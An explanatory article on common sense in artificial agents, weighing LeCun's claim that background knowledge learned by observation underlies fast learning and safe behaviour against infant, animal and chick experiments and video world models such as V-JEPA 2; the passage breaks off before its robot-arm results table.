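# Common sense in artificial agents: background knowledge, learning in few trials and safety in unfamiliar situations

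## What common sense is, and the claim that it rests on background knowledge

Common sense is the ability to use everyday knowledge of objects, space, causes and other agents to act sensibly in both ordinary and unfamiliar situations. Animals and people show it when they learn a skill after a few attempts, and when they avoid a serious mistake in circumstances they have never met. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to give it to machines since the 1950s. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed that animals and people learn how the world works mostly by watching it, with very little interaction and no particular task in view. He suggested that this background knowledge may be the basis of common sense, and may explain how they learn new skills in very few trials and avoid dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar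 situations.

Meta AI's blog post *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), published four months earlier, illustrates the idea with a teenager learning to drive. He may never have driven on snow, but he should know that snow can be slippery and that the car will skid if he drives too aggressively. In a similar example from LeCun's paper, a self-driving system may need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from a numerical reward) to find out that taking a bend too fast ends badly. A human driver can predict from an everyday grasp of physics that the car will skid.

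LeCun writes that it "can be hypothesized" that this knowledge "may constitute" the basis of common sense, and he claims priority for almost none of the paper's ideas. He traces the idea of an internal model of the world to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, and notes that control engineers have used predictive models since the 1950s. Gunning (2018) had also already connected quick learning with sensible behaviour. His *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, a document from the US defence research agency DARPA, described common sense as unstated background knowledge of the physical world, human motives and common facts. He argued that because machines lack this knowledge, they behave unreasonably in unforeseen situations and have trouble learning from new experience. LeCun's account is more specific about where the knowledge comes from and what form it takes, so more of its claims could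 turn out to be wrong.

### Four claims in one

The explanation bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the rest:

1. Animals and people gain their background knowledge mostly by observation.
2. They hold it as models of what is likely, what is plausible and what is impossible.
3. The knowledge shortens learning.
4. The knowledge prevents dangerous errors.

The example of the driver on snow illustrates well how a person avoids an error, but it gives almost no evidence about whether he learned that snow is slippery by observation. He may have watched cars slide, but he may equally have learned by action, from falling on an icy pavement as a child, or by language, from hearing a weather warning. Any of the three would make him slow down.

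LeCun has since put more weight on action. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, separate learning from observation ("System A") from learning through action ("System B") and argue that an autonomous learner needs both. They write that it is hard to tell causes from correlations by observation alone, and that children learn to walk by trial and error, by rolling, crawling and wobbling, with little help from watching adults. They also hold that no organism starts blank. Animals inherit a nervous system that has ready-made detectors for things like heights and looming objects, and that constrains what they can learn and how fast. The 2022 paper already included something similar, a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that rises near fire or extreme heat. The claim that background knowledge is learned "mostly by observation" therefore always allowed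 for other sources, and how much observation supplies is a question for research on infants and animals.

The claim about models is harder to establish, because a driver following a bare rule ("slow down on snow") would behave the same way on the first snowy morning. But a driver who has some idea of why tyres lose their grip can work out that he should also slow down on wet leaves or loose gravel, which the rule doesn't cover. LeCun's three grades help the driver decide what to plan for. He needs no plan for the car rising into the air, because that is impossible. A deer stepping into the road is unlikely, but plausible enough to justify a lower speed at dusk.

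Learning quickly and avoiding danger are also separate abilities. Someone who learned to drive in an afternoon could still skid off the road in the first snow, and someone who never learned to drive properly could avoid harming anyone by keeping to walking pace. LeCun's comparison of the teenager who learns in about 20 hours with machines that need millions of trials concerns only speed of learning. Avoiding danger also requires more than prediction. In LeCun's proposed design, the world model predicts the skid and a separate cost module rates how bad it would be. An agent that predicted skids perfectly but assigned them no cost would have no reason to avoid them.

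### Three definitions of common sense

Common sense has no agreed definition, and whether background knowledge explains it depends partly on the definition used. Three definitions have been influential or useful enough to compare, and they differ most in what would count as evidence.

The oldest of these definitions comes from John McCarthy, a founder of the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a program called the advice taker, which would work by manipulating sentences in a formal language. McCarthy said a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it. Suppose someone tells the program that snow lies on the road, that snow is slippery and that fast cars slide on slippery surfaces. If it concludes without further help that it should slow down, that is evidence of common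 sense, however it acquired its premises. McCarthy thought a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. This nearly reverses LeCun's order, in which knowledge gained by watching comes before language.

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2022) defines common sense as the ability to use ordinary knowledge from experience effectively to achieve practical goals, so drawing conclusions of this sort is not enough. A system that can say whether a grizzly bear outweighs a wheelbarrow has commonsense *knowledge*, but it may not use that knowledge in time to decide what to do. Brachman and Levesque argue that most of daily life is routine, and that common sense is the first resort when something unusual breaks the routine. If it yields no plausible next action, slower analysis takes over. One could therefore test for common sense by interrupting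 an agent during something it does every day and watching what it does next. For example, a driver taking his usual route to school after a night of snow would fail if he took a bend at his usual speed, even if he could recite the physics of friction.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020) study common sense without relying on language. Many tests of common sense use sentences such as "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to (changing "heavy" to "fragile" changes the answer). But Shanahan and colleagues argue that understanding even the first half of that sentence requires knowing what an object is, what falling is and how one event causes another. This grasp of objects, space and causality is the foundation of human common sense, and many other animals have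 it to some degree. The researchers look for it by testing whether an agent can solve unfamiliar tasks that depend on the same principle as earlier ones, on the first attempt or after a few, without further training.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A language model that gives sound advice about winter driving does well by McCarthy's definition, cannot be judged by Brachman and Levesque's until it has a task to carry out, and shows little that Shanahan and colleagues would accept as evidence of common sense. A crow that gets food out of an unfamiliar apparatus on its first try is strong evidence for Shanahan and colleagues, but McCarthy's test cannot be applied to it. LeCun's claim is closest to Shanahan and colleagues' view, since it concerns animals, action and small numbers of trials. None of the three definitions limits harm, so an agent could wreck something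 on its first two attempts at a new problem, solve it on the third, and still count as having common sense. The claim about dangerous errors therefore needs a separate measure.

### Agents with and without a world model

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a program. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action based on what it perceives. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the policy as π(a | h, g), the probability that the agent takes action a given the task g and the history h of what it has seen and done. A reward is a number that measures progress on the task, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward.

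A world model is an internal model that predicts how a situation will develop, on its own or after a given action. In its simplest form it too is a probability, P(s′ | s, a), the chance that the world moves to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A policy, by contrast, yields actions. The term is also used more loosely; Zhu notes that researchers apply it to learned simulators and video generators, among other things.

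A prior is the weight that a learner gives to each possibility before it sees any evidence from the task, as when the new driver thinks a skid on snow is quite probable before he has driven on any. Transfer is the use of what an agent learned on other tasks in a new one. A transfer test measures this with tasks that share a principle with the training tasks but differ in appearance and arrangement, and it allows no further training.

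A small example shows what a world model adds. A delivery robot can reach a house by a short, steep path worth 5 points or a long, flat one worth 3, and a fall scores −10. Robot A stores only the average score of each path. After ten dry trips up the steep path, its average there is 5. Then it snows. The average contains no information about snow, so the robot takes the steep path and falls. The average drops to (50 − 10)/11, or about 3.6, which is still above 3, so the robot takes the steep path again the next morning and falls again. The average is now 2.5, and the robot switches to the flat path. It stays on the flat path after the snow melts, because it makes no new trips up the steep path that could raise that path's average.

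Robot B has learned, perhaps in a level yard, that wheels slip on snow, and it knows that a machine that slips on a slope falls over. On the first snowy morning it uses its model to predict the result of each path, gets −10 for the steep one and 3 for the flat one, and takes the flat path without falling. When the snow melts, it goes back to the steep path. Researchers call Robot A's way of learning model-free and Robot B's model-based. Shanahan and colleagues explain that a transition model lets an agent rehearse actions internally instead of trying them in the world, and that a good model also works for objects the agent has never encountered. The errors in a bad model carry over just as easily. If Robot B had learned in its yard that wheels grip on snow, it would have taken the steep path and fallen.

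### Quick learning and caution without a world model

Robot A is deliberately simple. A model-free robot with a camera, trained on thousands of slippery slopes, might well refuse the snowy path at first sight without predicting anything. Behaviour is therefore hard to interpret as evidence, because both of the abilities that LeCun wants to explain have other possible causes.

Caution can require little background knowledge. An animal with an inherited detector for heights can back away from a cliff without any expectation about falling. A robot that halts whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar will never skid, but it also won't make any deliveries in winter. Quick success is nearly as ambiguous a sign of such knowledge. Squirrels open nuts very well, but Shanahan and colleagues point out that the skill may be innate, learned through practice, or both, and that it provides little support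 for the idea that squirrels understand containers. Keas, parrots from New Zealand, extract food even from objects that are new to them, which is better evidence, though they may simply be working at cracks and seams like those on natural food. People also approach new tasks with rules of thumb and analogies to cases that look similar.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, since an agent can always consult the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that counts against the strongest form of that view. It shows that any agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Each choice shows which goal the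 agent is more likely to achieve, and from enough choices one can calculate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. By this argument, even a capable "model-free" agent has a world model, spread through its policy. The paper also proves that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can be perfect at its task while its choices carry no information about those probabilities.

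The theorem is weaker support for LeCun than it may look. It shows that the policy encodes a model, and leaves open whether the agent plans with it. It also assumes an environment that the agent can observe completely, an assumption that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes, along with the degree of generality that the proof requires. More important for safety, the guarantee is poor for rare events. If an agent handles goals of up to n successive steps, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the model recovered from its policy is at most

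√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the event. Take n = 50 and δ = 0.04. For an event that happens half the time, the error is at most about 10 percentage points, so the model must be roughly right. For a skid that happens once in a hundred trips, the limit is about 2 percentage points, twice the probability of the skid itself. An agent can meet that standard of competence with a model in which the car never skids.

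## Where infants and animals get their background knowledge

Five-month-olds cannot have learned what they know about objects through language, and they can have learned only a little of it by handling things, because they reach clumsily and do not yet crawl. Young infants are therefore a good test of LeCun's claim that background knowledge comes mostly from observation. Since they cannot answer questions, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget judged what they knew by what they did. He noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, although they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the belief that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight.

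### The rotating screen

An infant might fail Piaget's test only because it cannot yet combine two actions, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) described a test that required only looking. It tested 21 infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old. Each sat on a parent's lap in front of a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. An experimenter swung the screen up and away through 180 degrees and then back. She repeated this until the infant's looking time on three trials in a row had fallen to half that on the first three, which took about seven trials. Psychologists call this decline habituation.

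The experimenter then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, it continued through the full half-circle as if the box had vanished, then came back to reveal the box intact. (The trick relied on a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box. When the screen reached 120 degrees, the experimenter switched the lights and the infant saw the other stage.)

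The infants had just watched the full half-circle several times, so a baby who had forgotten the box should look longer at the shorter swing, which was new. A baby who remembered the box and expected it to stop the screen should look longer at the full swing, which was impossible. The infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of test trials (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004). With 22 other infants, the experimenters stood the box to one side, so that neither swing was impossible, and found no overall preference (p = 0.42). They inferred that five-month-olds know a hidden box still exists and expect one solid object to block another. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, obtained the same result at 4½ months and, among infants who habituated quickly, at 3½.

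This is the violation-of-expectation method, in which researchers infer what an infant, animal or model expects from its stronger reaction to an impossible event than to a matched possible one. For video models, the reaction is a surprise score. The control result was less clear than the overall figure suggests. Even with the box out of the way, infants who saw the long swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, so infants may find the long swing somewhat interesting in itself.

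### Novelty or impossibility

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, argued that infants in this task respond to whether a sight is familiar or new. Infants tend to prefer a familiar sight after a brief exposure, and turn to something new once they have taken it in. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, cite an experiment in which infants of 3½ months preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds of looking and a new one after 30. Infants who were still taking in the long swing would therefore look longer at it whether or not they remembered the box. Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the long swing with no block, the short swing up to a block, or the long swing apparently through a block. They then showed every infant all three, along with a short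 swing that had no block, and concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined the looking times.

Margoni and colleagues reply that a lingering interest in the long swing should have appeared even when the box stood to one side. It should also have been strongest in infants who had not habituated, but in Baillargeon's youngest group those infants looked equally at both events. Other experiments provide more persuasive evidence. In one, infants of 4½ months had no preliminary trials, so neither test event was more familiar than the other. They saw a gloved hand release a box either on a platform or in midair, and the box stayed where it was in both cases. They looked longer when the box was in midair, but not if the hand kept hold of it.

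In another experiment, infants of 5½ months watched a toy rabbit pass behind a screen that had a window in its upper half. They looked longer when a tall rabbit, which should have shown in the window, didn't appear there than when the rabbit was too short to show. Other infants first saw two tall rabbits, one on either side of the screen, and afterwards looked equally long at both events. They had apparently worked out that one rabbit could go behind the screen on the left and the other come out on the right. A preference for new or familiar sights would not easily explain this result.

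Margoni and colleagues admit that their review is not neutral, and one of them, Baillargeon, helped to invent the method. Paulus (2022) considers its assumptions so questionable that infant psychology should abandon it, whereas Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important tool. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tests the dispute statistically by pooling 76 studies of 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. In each study, the expected event was visually new but unsurprising, so any increase in looking from the last habituation trial to that event measured the effect of visual novelty. Any further increase for the unexpected event measured surprise.

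Visual novelty added about 1.7 seconds to infants' looking time (0.24 standard deviations), and surprise added about 2.1 seconds (0.29). Infants who habituated faster reacted more strongly only to new sights, while younger infants reacted more strongly only to unexpected events, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to visual novelty. One check suggested that studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature, but another did not. Correcting for missing studies lowered the surprise effect to 0.17 or 0.23, which is small but above zero. Many of the 76 studies concerned the goals of people or characters rather than solid objects, but Kunin and colleagues found no evidence that the surprise effect differed between the two.

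The rotating-screen experiment does not seem to have been repeated in a large study across many laboratories, but a well-known experiment on infants' social judgement has. The original 2007 study reported that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who hinders it. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* repeated the test with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and did not find this preference. Of the 567 infants included in the analysis, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would give. This result does not bear directly on what infants know about solid objects, but it is a reason for caution about any infant result that rests on small samples. Kosie (2023) describes a large study of when infants prefer familiar sights to new ones, which would test the assumption behind Bogartz and colleagues' objection.

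Infants probably do expect the screen to stop. However, the method can show only whether an event violates their expectations. Margoni and colleagues warn that twice the difference in looking time does not mean twice the surprise, so these experiments cannot establish whether infants hold LeCun's three grades of likely, plausible and impossible. The experiments also do not show where the expectation came from. Infants may have learned it from experience, since one who is awake for ten hours a day has been looking at the world for about 1,500 hours by the age of five months.

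### Knowledge supplied by evolution

Elizabeth Spelke, one of the three psychologists who ran the screen experiment, thinks that infants do not have to learn that objects persist. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler proposed that people are born with a few separate systems of knowledge, covering objects, the actions of agents, number and space. They argued that other animals have these systems too, and that later learning builds on them. The object system has three principles: objects hold together as they move (cohesion), travel along unbroken paths (continuity), and affect each other only when they touch (contact).

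The best argument that infants do not get all their knowledge from experience is that what they know does not match what they see. Nearly every object around a baby has its own colour, texture and outline, so a baby who learned by watching should soon use these to tell where one object ends and the next begins. *Gestalt relations and object perception*, a paper from Spelke's laboratory, reports that infants of 3 and 5 months did not. They treated two touching objects of different colours, textures and shapes as one object when the two stood still or moved together, and as two when they moved separately. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) found that 4-month-olds' looking fitted the principle that an object moves continuously, but found no evidence that they used its speed to judge whether they were seeing the same object again. An object's speed is as visible as its path, so if infants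 learned only from experience, one might expect them to learn from both.

Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, write that core knowledge can sometimes be observed in newborns. Other species share some of it. Margoni and colleagues report that rooks, birds of the crow family, look longer at an object that floats in midair, one that stays up against the side of a base, and one that rests on a base by only a small part of its underside. Infants detect all three from about six months. Chimpanzees react to the floating object and the barely supported one, but not to the one against the side of the base. These similarities are consistent with a common inheritance, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because rooks and chimpanzees also see things fall throughout their lives and could have learned from that.

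In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued more broadly that animals inherit much of what they appear to learn quickly. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hunts without being taught. Zador argued that such animals have neither the time nor the data to learn these skills from nothing. In his account, evolution wired most of the ability into their nervous systems over a vast number of lives, and each animal's own learning completes it.

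Zador also calculated how much a genome could pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth 2 bits of information, or 6 billion bits in all. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and naming the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador concluded that the genome must contain compact rules for growing a brain, and he called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

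The genomic bottleneck also limits Zador's own argument. A genome limited to general rules might encode an expectation that objects persist, but it has no room for a catalogue of particular facts. Zador's examples are also mostly skills. A spider may inherit a policy for hunting without inheriting any prediction of what its prey will do, which would make it competent without a model of the world. Spelke's principles come closer to background knowledge in LeCun's sense, since they describe how objects behave rather than what to do.

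### Knowledge gained by watching

LeCun reads the same infant research differently. On his account, object permanence doesn't have to be built in, because learning to predict leads to it. His 2022 paper notes that babies can do little but watch the world in their first weeks and months, and that their knowledge appears in a rough order, with object permanence well before gravity and inertia. He suggested that each idea makes the next one easier to learn. Suppose a baby's brain only tries to predict what it will see next. As the baby's head moves, near things shift across the view more than far things do, and the simplest way to predict those shifts is to assume that every point has a depth. Once the brain represents depth, it can tell where one surface hides another and which patches move together as one object. Objects that slip behind others almost always reappear, so the brain will predict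 better if it keeps track of them while they are hidden.

The strongest evidence that infants learn their background knowledge is that it grows piecemeal. Hespos and Baillargeon found in 2001 that infants of 4½ months notice when a tall object disappears behind a screen too short to hide it, but infants do not notice the same thing with a container until they are about 7½ months old. The two events look alike, and the same rule about height governs both. If infants were born with that rule as a single principle, they should apply it to every kind of event at once. Instead, they seem to learn about each kind separately.

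Older infants can also form a precise expectation after a few minutes of watching. In an experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, 11-month-olds saw a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track, six times. They then looked longer when a small cylinder sent the bug to the far end than when a large one did. Other infants, who had seen the medium cylinder send the bug all the way, looked equally long at both, since they had no reason to think the small cylinder too weak. Six observations were enough for the infants to judge whether a cylinder was big enough to send the bug to the far end, but they would have taught little to a baby who did not already expect a bigger cylinder to push harder. By 11 months, babies have had many chances to learn this by handling objects as well as watching them, and the infants in this experiment had handled the cylinders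 beforehand.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine can learn a child's expectations about the physical world by watching what a child sees. They trained a video-prediction model on 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children. Given pairs of videos, one physically possible and the other not, the model identified the impossible one 50% of the time, which is chance. A larger model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of varied video reached 52%, and people scored about 96%. The result is only weak evidence against LeCun's view, because two models of a similar design can share a weakness that a brain lacks, and a baby awake for ten hours a day gets 472 hours of visual experience in less than seven weeks. Su and colleagues suggest that the models' poor scores may have more to do with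 information missing from the video, since a child knows when it has turned its own head or pushed something, while a camera records only the change in the picture.

### Knowledge gained by acting

Piaget thought that infants build their idea of an object out of their own actions on it. The experiment people most often cite for the importance of action comes from Richard Held and Alan Hein's *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in complete darkness until they were between 8 and 12 weeks old. After that, each pair spent three hours a day in a small round room with striped walls and the rest of the day in the dark. One kitten wore a harness and walked around the room. A bar across a central post linked it to a small gondola that carried the other kitten, so whenever the first kitten walked or turned,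 the second made the same movement without using its legs. Both kittens saw much the same stripes going past, but only the first controlled the movement with its own actions.

Held and Hein then tested whether the kittens could use sight to guide their movements. The active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and blinked at an approaching object. On a visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a shallow drop on one side and a deep drop on the other, they stepped down on the shallow side all twelve times. The passive kittens did not stretch out their paws or blink in the same way, and they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. On the strongest reading, an animal learns little it can use from sight alone, because it has to discover how its view changes when it moves itself.

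However, the passive kittens behaved normally on the same tests after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room. Two days is long enough to learn how depth relates to one's own steps, but a short time to learn what depth is. The passive kittens may have seen the drop well enough, but learned in the gondola that moving their legs didn't change what they saw. The experiment is good evidence that action teaches an animal to connect sight with movement. It is much weaker evidence that an animal needs action to know that objects are solid or that they persist, which Held and Hein did not test.

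The infant results support the same conclusion. Five-month-olds look longer at the impossible screen several months before they search under cloths. Baillargeon and colleagues suggested that searching begins at eight or nine months because that is when infants are finding out which actions produce which results, by pushing and pulling things and putting them in and out of containers. If so, infants know that the toy is there before they learn, through practice, how to get it. But action may also help them learn about objects later on. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, note that infants explore more after an event has violated their expectations, and suggest that they may be looking for an explanation. A baby who picks up and drops a toy that seemed to float is testing it, and could learn things that would take much longer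 to learn from chance events.

### Chicks with a known visual history

Researchers can separate inherited knowledge from experience in chicks by hatching the eggs in darkness and controlling everything the chicks see from then on. Nobody can raise human infants this way, which is called controlled rearing, so the two can't be separated cleanly in infants. Chicks walk within hours of hatching, so researchers can test what they know by watching where they go. Chicks also imprint, which means they become attached to a conspicuous moving object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it, much as they would a hen.

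Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported in 2005 that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience preferred to approach moving dots that traced a walking hen over dots that moved in other ways. They also preferred dots that traced a walking cat, so they seem to have had a general preference for things that move like animals rather than an inborn image of their mother. This preference makes a chick spend its first hours looking at its mother, which is what it most needs to learn about. *Priors in Animal and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Elisabetta Versace, Vallortigara and colleagues, discusses such inherited tendencies.

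Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, used a method similar to the rotating-screen experiment. They reared each chick alone with a small object as its companion and let it practise following the object behind one of two identical screens. In the test, the object disappeared without the chick seeing where it went, and the chick faced two screens that differed in height, width or slant. One screen could have hidden the object, while the other was too low, too narrow or too flat against the floor. The chicks chose the screen that could have hidden it, even when the experimenters had kept them from touching or pecking the object beforehand. They are therefore unlikely to have learned through action that the object was solid.

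Justin Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, tested object permanence more severely in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024). They raised one group of chicks in a virtual world, shown on screens, where no object ever passed behind another, and these chicks still succeeded at object-permanence tasks. For another group, objects that went out of view always reappeared somewhere else, as if they had teleported. These chicks saw thousands of violations of object permanence and no normal cases. A learner that relied on observation should have come to expect the teleporting, but the chicks acted as if the object had stayed where it disappeared, just as chicks from a natural world do.

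This is the best evidence that at least one piece of background knowledge, object permanence, does not come from watching. But the genome may not specify it directly. Wood and colleagues concluded that the ability develops before hatching, and a developing brain is active before it sees anything, so some of the process could resemble learning. The result also may not apply to humans. A chick has to follow its mother on its first day, whereas a baby can spend months lying still, and a species with a long childhood may have evolved to rely more on experience.

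Other experiments with chicks show how much they learn from experience. Wood (2013) raised chicks for their first week with a single virtual object, which they saw only from a 60-degree range of viewpoints. In the second week, they could recognize it from angles they had never seen. But when Justin and Samantha Wood (2018) raised chicks with objects whose views did not change smoothly over time, the chicks did not develop this ability. Chicks cannot inherit a memory of a particular object, and it seems they cannot form a proper one without seeing the object turn smoothly. LeCun's account predicts the second finding well, since a brain that learns by predicting the next view needs each view to follow from the last.

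### Accumulated over a lifetime, or over evolution

The background knowledge LeCun describes is mainly what an individual animal accumulates after birth. The chick experiments suggest that some of it accumulated over many generations instead. Whether knowledge can evolve or has to be learned depends mostly on how long the fact stays true. Solid objects blocked one another long before chickens or people existed, so natural selection had time to favour brains that assume this, and the principle is short enough to fit through Zador's bottleneck. Only some human ancestors lived with snow, and none lived with cars. The teenager who slows down on a snowy road may therefore have inherited the expectation that the car cannot pass through a tree, learned that snow is slippery by watching or hearing about it, and learned how hard to press the brake through practice.

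The distinction affects how we compare people with machines. If the teenager brings only 17 years of observation to his driving lessons, a machine that watched enough video might match him. But if he also brings the results of evolution, counting only those 17 years leaves out most of his training. Zador argued that the long training of an artificial network may resemble evolution more than childhood, in which case a machine's millions of trials are not obviously inefficient.

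Inherited knowledge can also be harder to correct than learned knowledge. A prior that no evidence can shift saves an animal from learning and protects it from being misled by a few odd events. But if the world changes, the animal will keep acting on that prior. The chicks, for example, kept looking for an object in one place even though it had gone somewhere else every time they had watched it.

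## Learning background knowledge by predicting video

A video model starts training with random weights and no evolved knowledge, so it offers a cleaner test than an infant of how much a learner can get from watching alone. Its engineers still influence what it learns by choosing its architecture and videos. LeCun's 2022 paper proposed a design for such a learner, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have since trained JEPAs on up to a million hours of video and tested them on computer versions of the infant experiments. The results bear on the first two of LeCun's four claims, that background knowledge comes mostly from observation and that it takes the form of a model of what is likely, plausible and impossible.

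### How a JEPA learns

Suppose a JEPA is learning from dashboard footage of a wooded road at dusk. It receives the first part of a clip, x, and has to predict the rest, y. Training repeats four steps:

1. An encoder, a neural network that turns video into a long list of numbers called a representation, converts x into E(x).
2. A second encoder converts y into its own representation, Ē(y).
3. A predictor takes E(x) and produces a guess at Ē(y).
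4. The training procedure measures the distance between the guess and Ē(y), and adjusts the weights to make it smaller.

A JEPA predicts a representation of the video rather than its pixels, so its encoders can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf beside the road will flutter. The representation can still include the position of the car ahead, which is predictable because the car moves smoothly.

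Some of the future is not in x at all. A deer at the roadside may step out or stay where it is, and both are worth representing. LeCun's design therefore gives the predictor P an extra input, a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x leaves open. With one value of z the predictor produces a deer in the road, and with another a deer on the verge. The model's error on a clip is the distance D that remains after it has chosen the most favourable z:

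F(x, y) = min over z of D( Ē(y), P(E(x), z) )

The variable z must contain little information, since otherwise it could contain the whole answer and the predictor could ignore x. This part of the design comes closest to LeCun's three grades. A future is plausible if some value of z produces it and impossible if none does.

The best-known JEPA for video leaves z out. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, blanked out patches of each clip and trained the model to predict their representations from the rest. The training procedure minimizes

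‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

where x is the clip with its gaps, y is the complete clip, Δ tells the predictor which patches are missing, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. (The symbol sg concerns a danger that the next part explains.) The predictor makes a single guess for each gap. To see what follows from that, let one number in the representation be 1 if the deer steps out and 0 if it does not, and let deer step out one time in ten. A guess p between 0 and 1 has an expected error of

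0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

which is smallest at p = 0. The best single guess is that deer never move. When one does, the error is 1, exactly as it would be if the deer had appeared out of thin air. A model trained this way can separate the expected from the unexpected, but it has no obvious means of separating the unlikely from the impossible.

### Why the loss can collapse

A JEPA can minimize its loss without learning anything. If the encoders turn every video into the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can output zeros every time and make no error. Engineers call this collapse. It is possible because a JEPA produces its own targets. A model that predicts pixels cannot collapse in this way, because training does not change the pixels it must match.

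V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse with two devices. Its second encoder is a slow copy of the first, and after each training step its weights move a small fraction of the way towards the first encoder's. The "stop-gradient", written sg, keeps the training procedure from adjusting the copy directly to make its output easier to predict. The trivial solution still has zero loss, but in practice training does not end up there, and nobody fully understands why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, that training with these two devices does not in general minimize any well-defined quantity.

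Their own model, LeWorldModel, replaces both devices with a second term in the loss:

‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(S)

The first term compares the predicted representation of the next video frame with the actual one. The second projects the set S of representations from a batch of video onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes any direction along which they do not form a bell curve. If every frame had the same representation, each projection would be a single spike and the penalty would be large. Only the weight λ needs tuning. The only earlier method that also trained all its parts together from pixels had six such settings. The model is small (15 million parameters), and a single graphics processor can train it in a few hours.

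### The case for predicting pixels

Video generators instead predict the picture itself. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list OpenAI's Sora, Google DeepMind's Genie and Nvidia's Cosmos alongside V-JEPA 2 as attempts to build a simulator of the world, though they note that researchers disagree about whether Sora has a world model.

Assran and colleagues argue that generators waste computation by predicting pixels. A generator has to predict the position of every blade of grass in a field, and computing all that detail makes planning slow. But generators need no protection against collapse, and an engineer can watch the predicted video and see where it goes wrong, which nobody can do with a list of numbers. Many generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into video step by step, so from the same opening they can produce one clip in which the deer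 crosses and another in which it stays. LeCun intended z to allow for different outcomes in roughly this way. Generators are also less able to leave out small details, which sometimes matter.

### From watching to moving a robot arm

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. This data did not record anyone's actions, so the model could fill in gaps in a video but could not predict what would happen if a robot moved its hand. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm controlled by a human operator. For each frame, this predictor also received the gripper's position and next movement. The videos included both successes and failures, and were not labeled as either.

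An operator gives the resulting system, V-JEPA 2-AC, a photograph of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The system encodes the photograph and the current camera view. It then draws 800 candidate movements at random, predicts the representation each would lead to, keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to the goal's, and draws a new batch around them. After ten rounds it carries out the best movement, takes another picture and repeats the process. It minimizes only the distance to the goal photograph, so it has no penalty for crushing the cup on the way. LeCun's design assigns such penalties to a separate cost module.

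Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate operators using over a million robot recordings. They then trained Octo further on the same collection of robot videos. The figures below are averages across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

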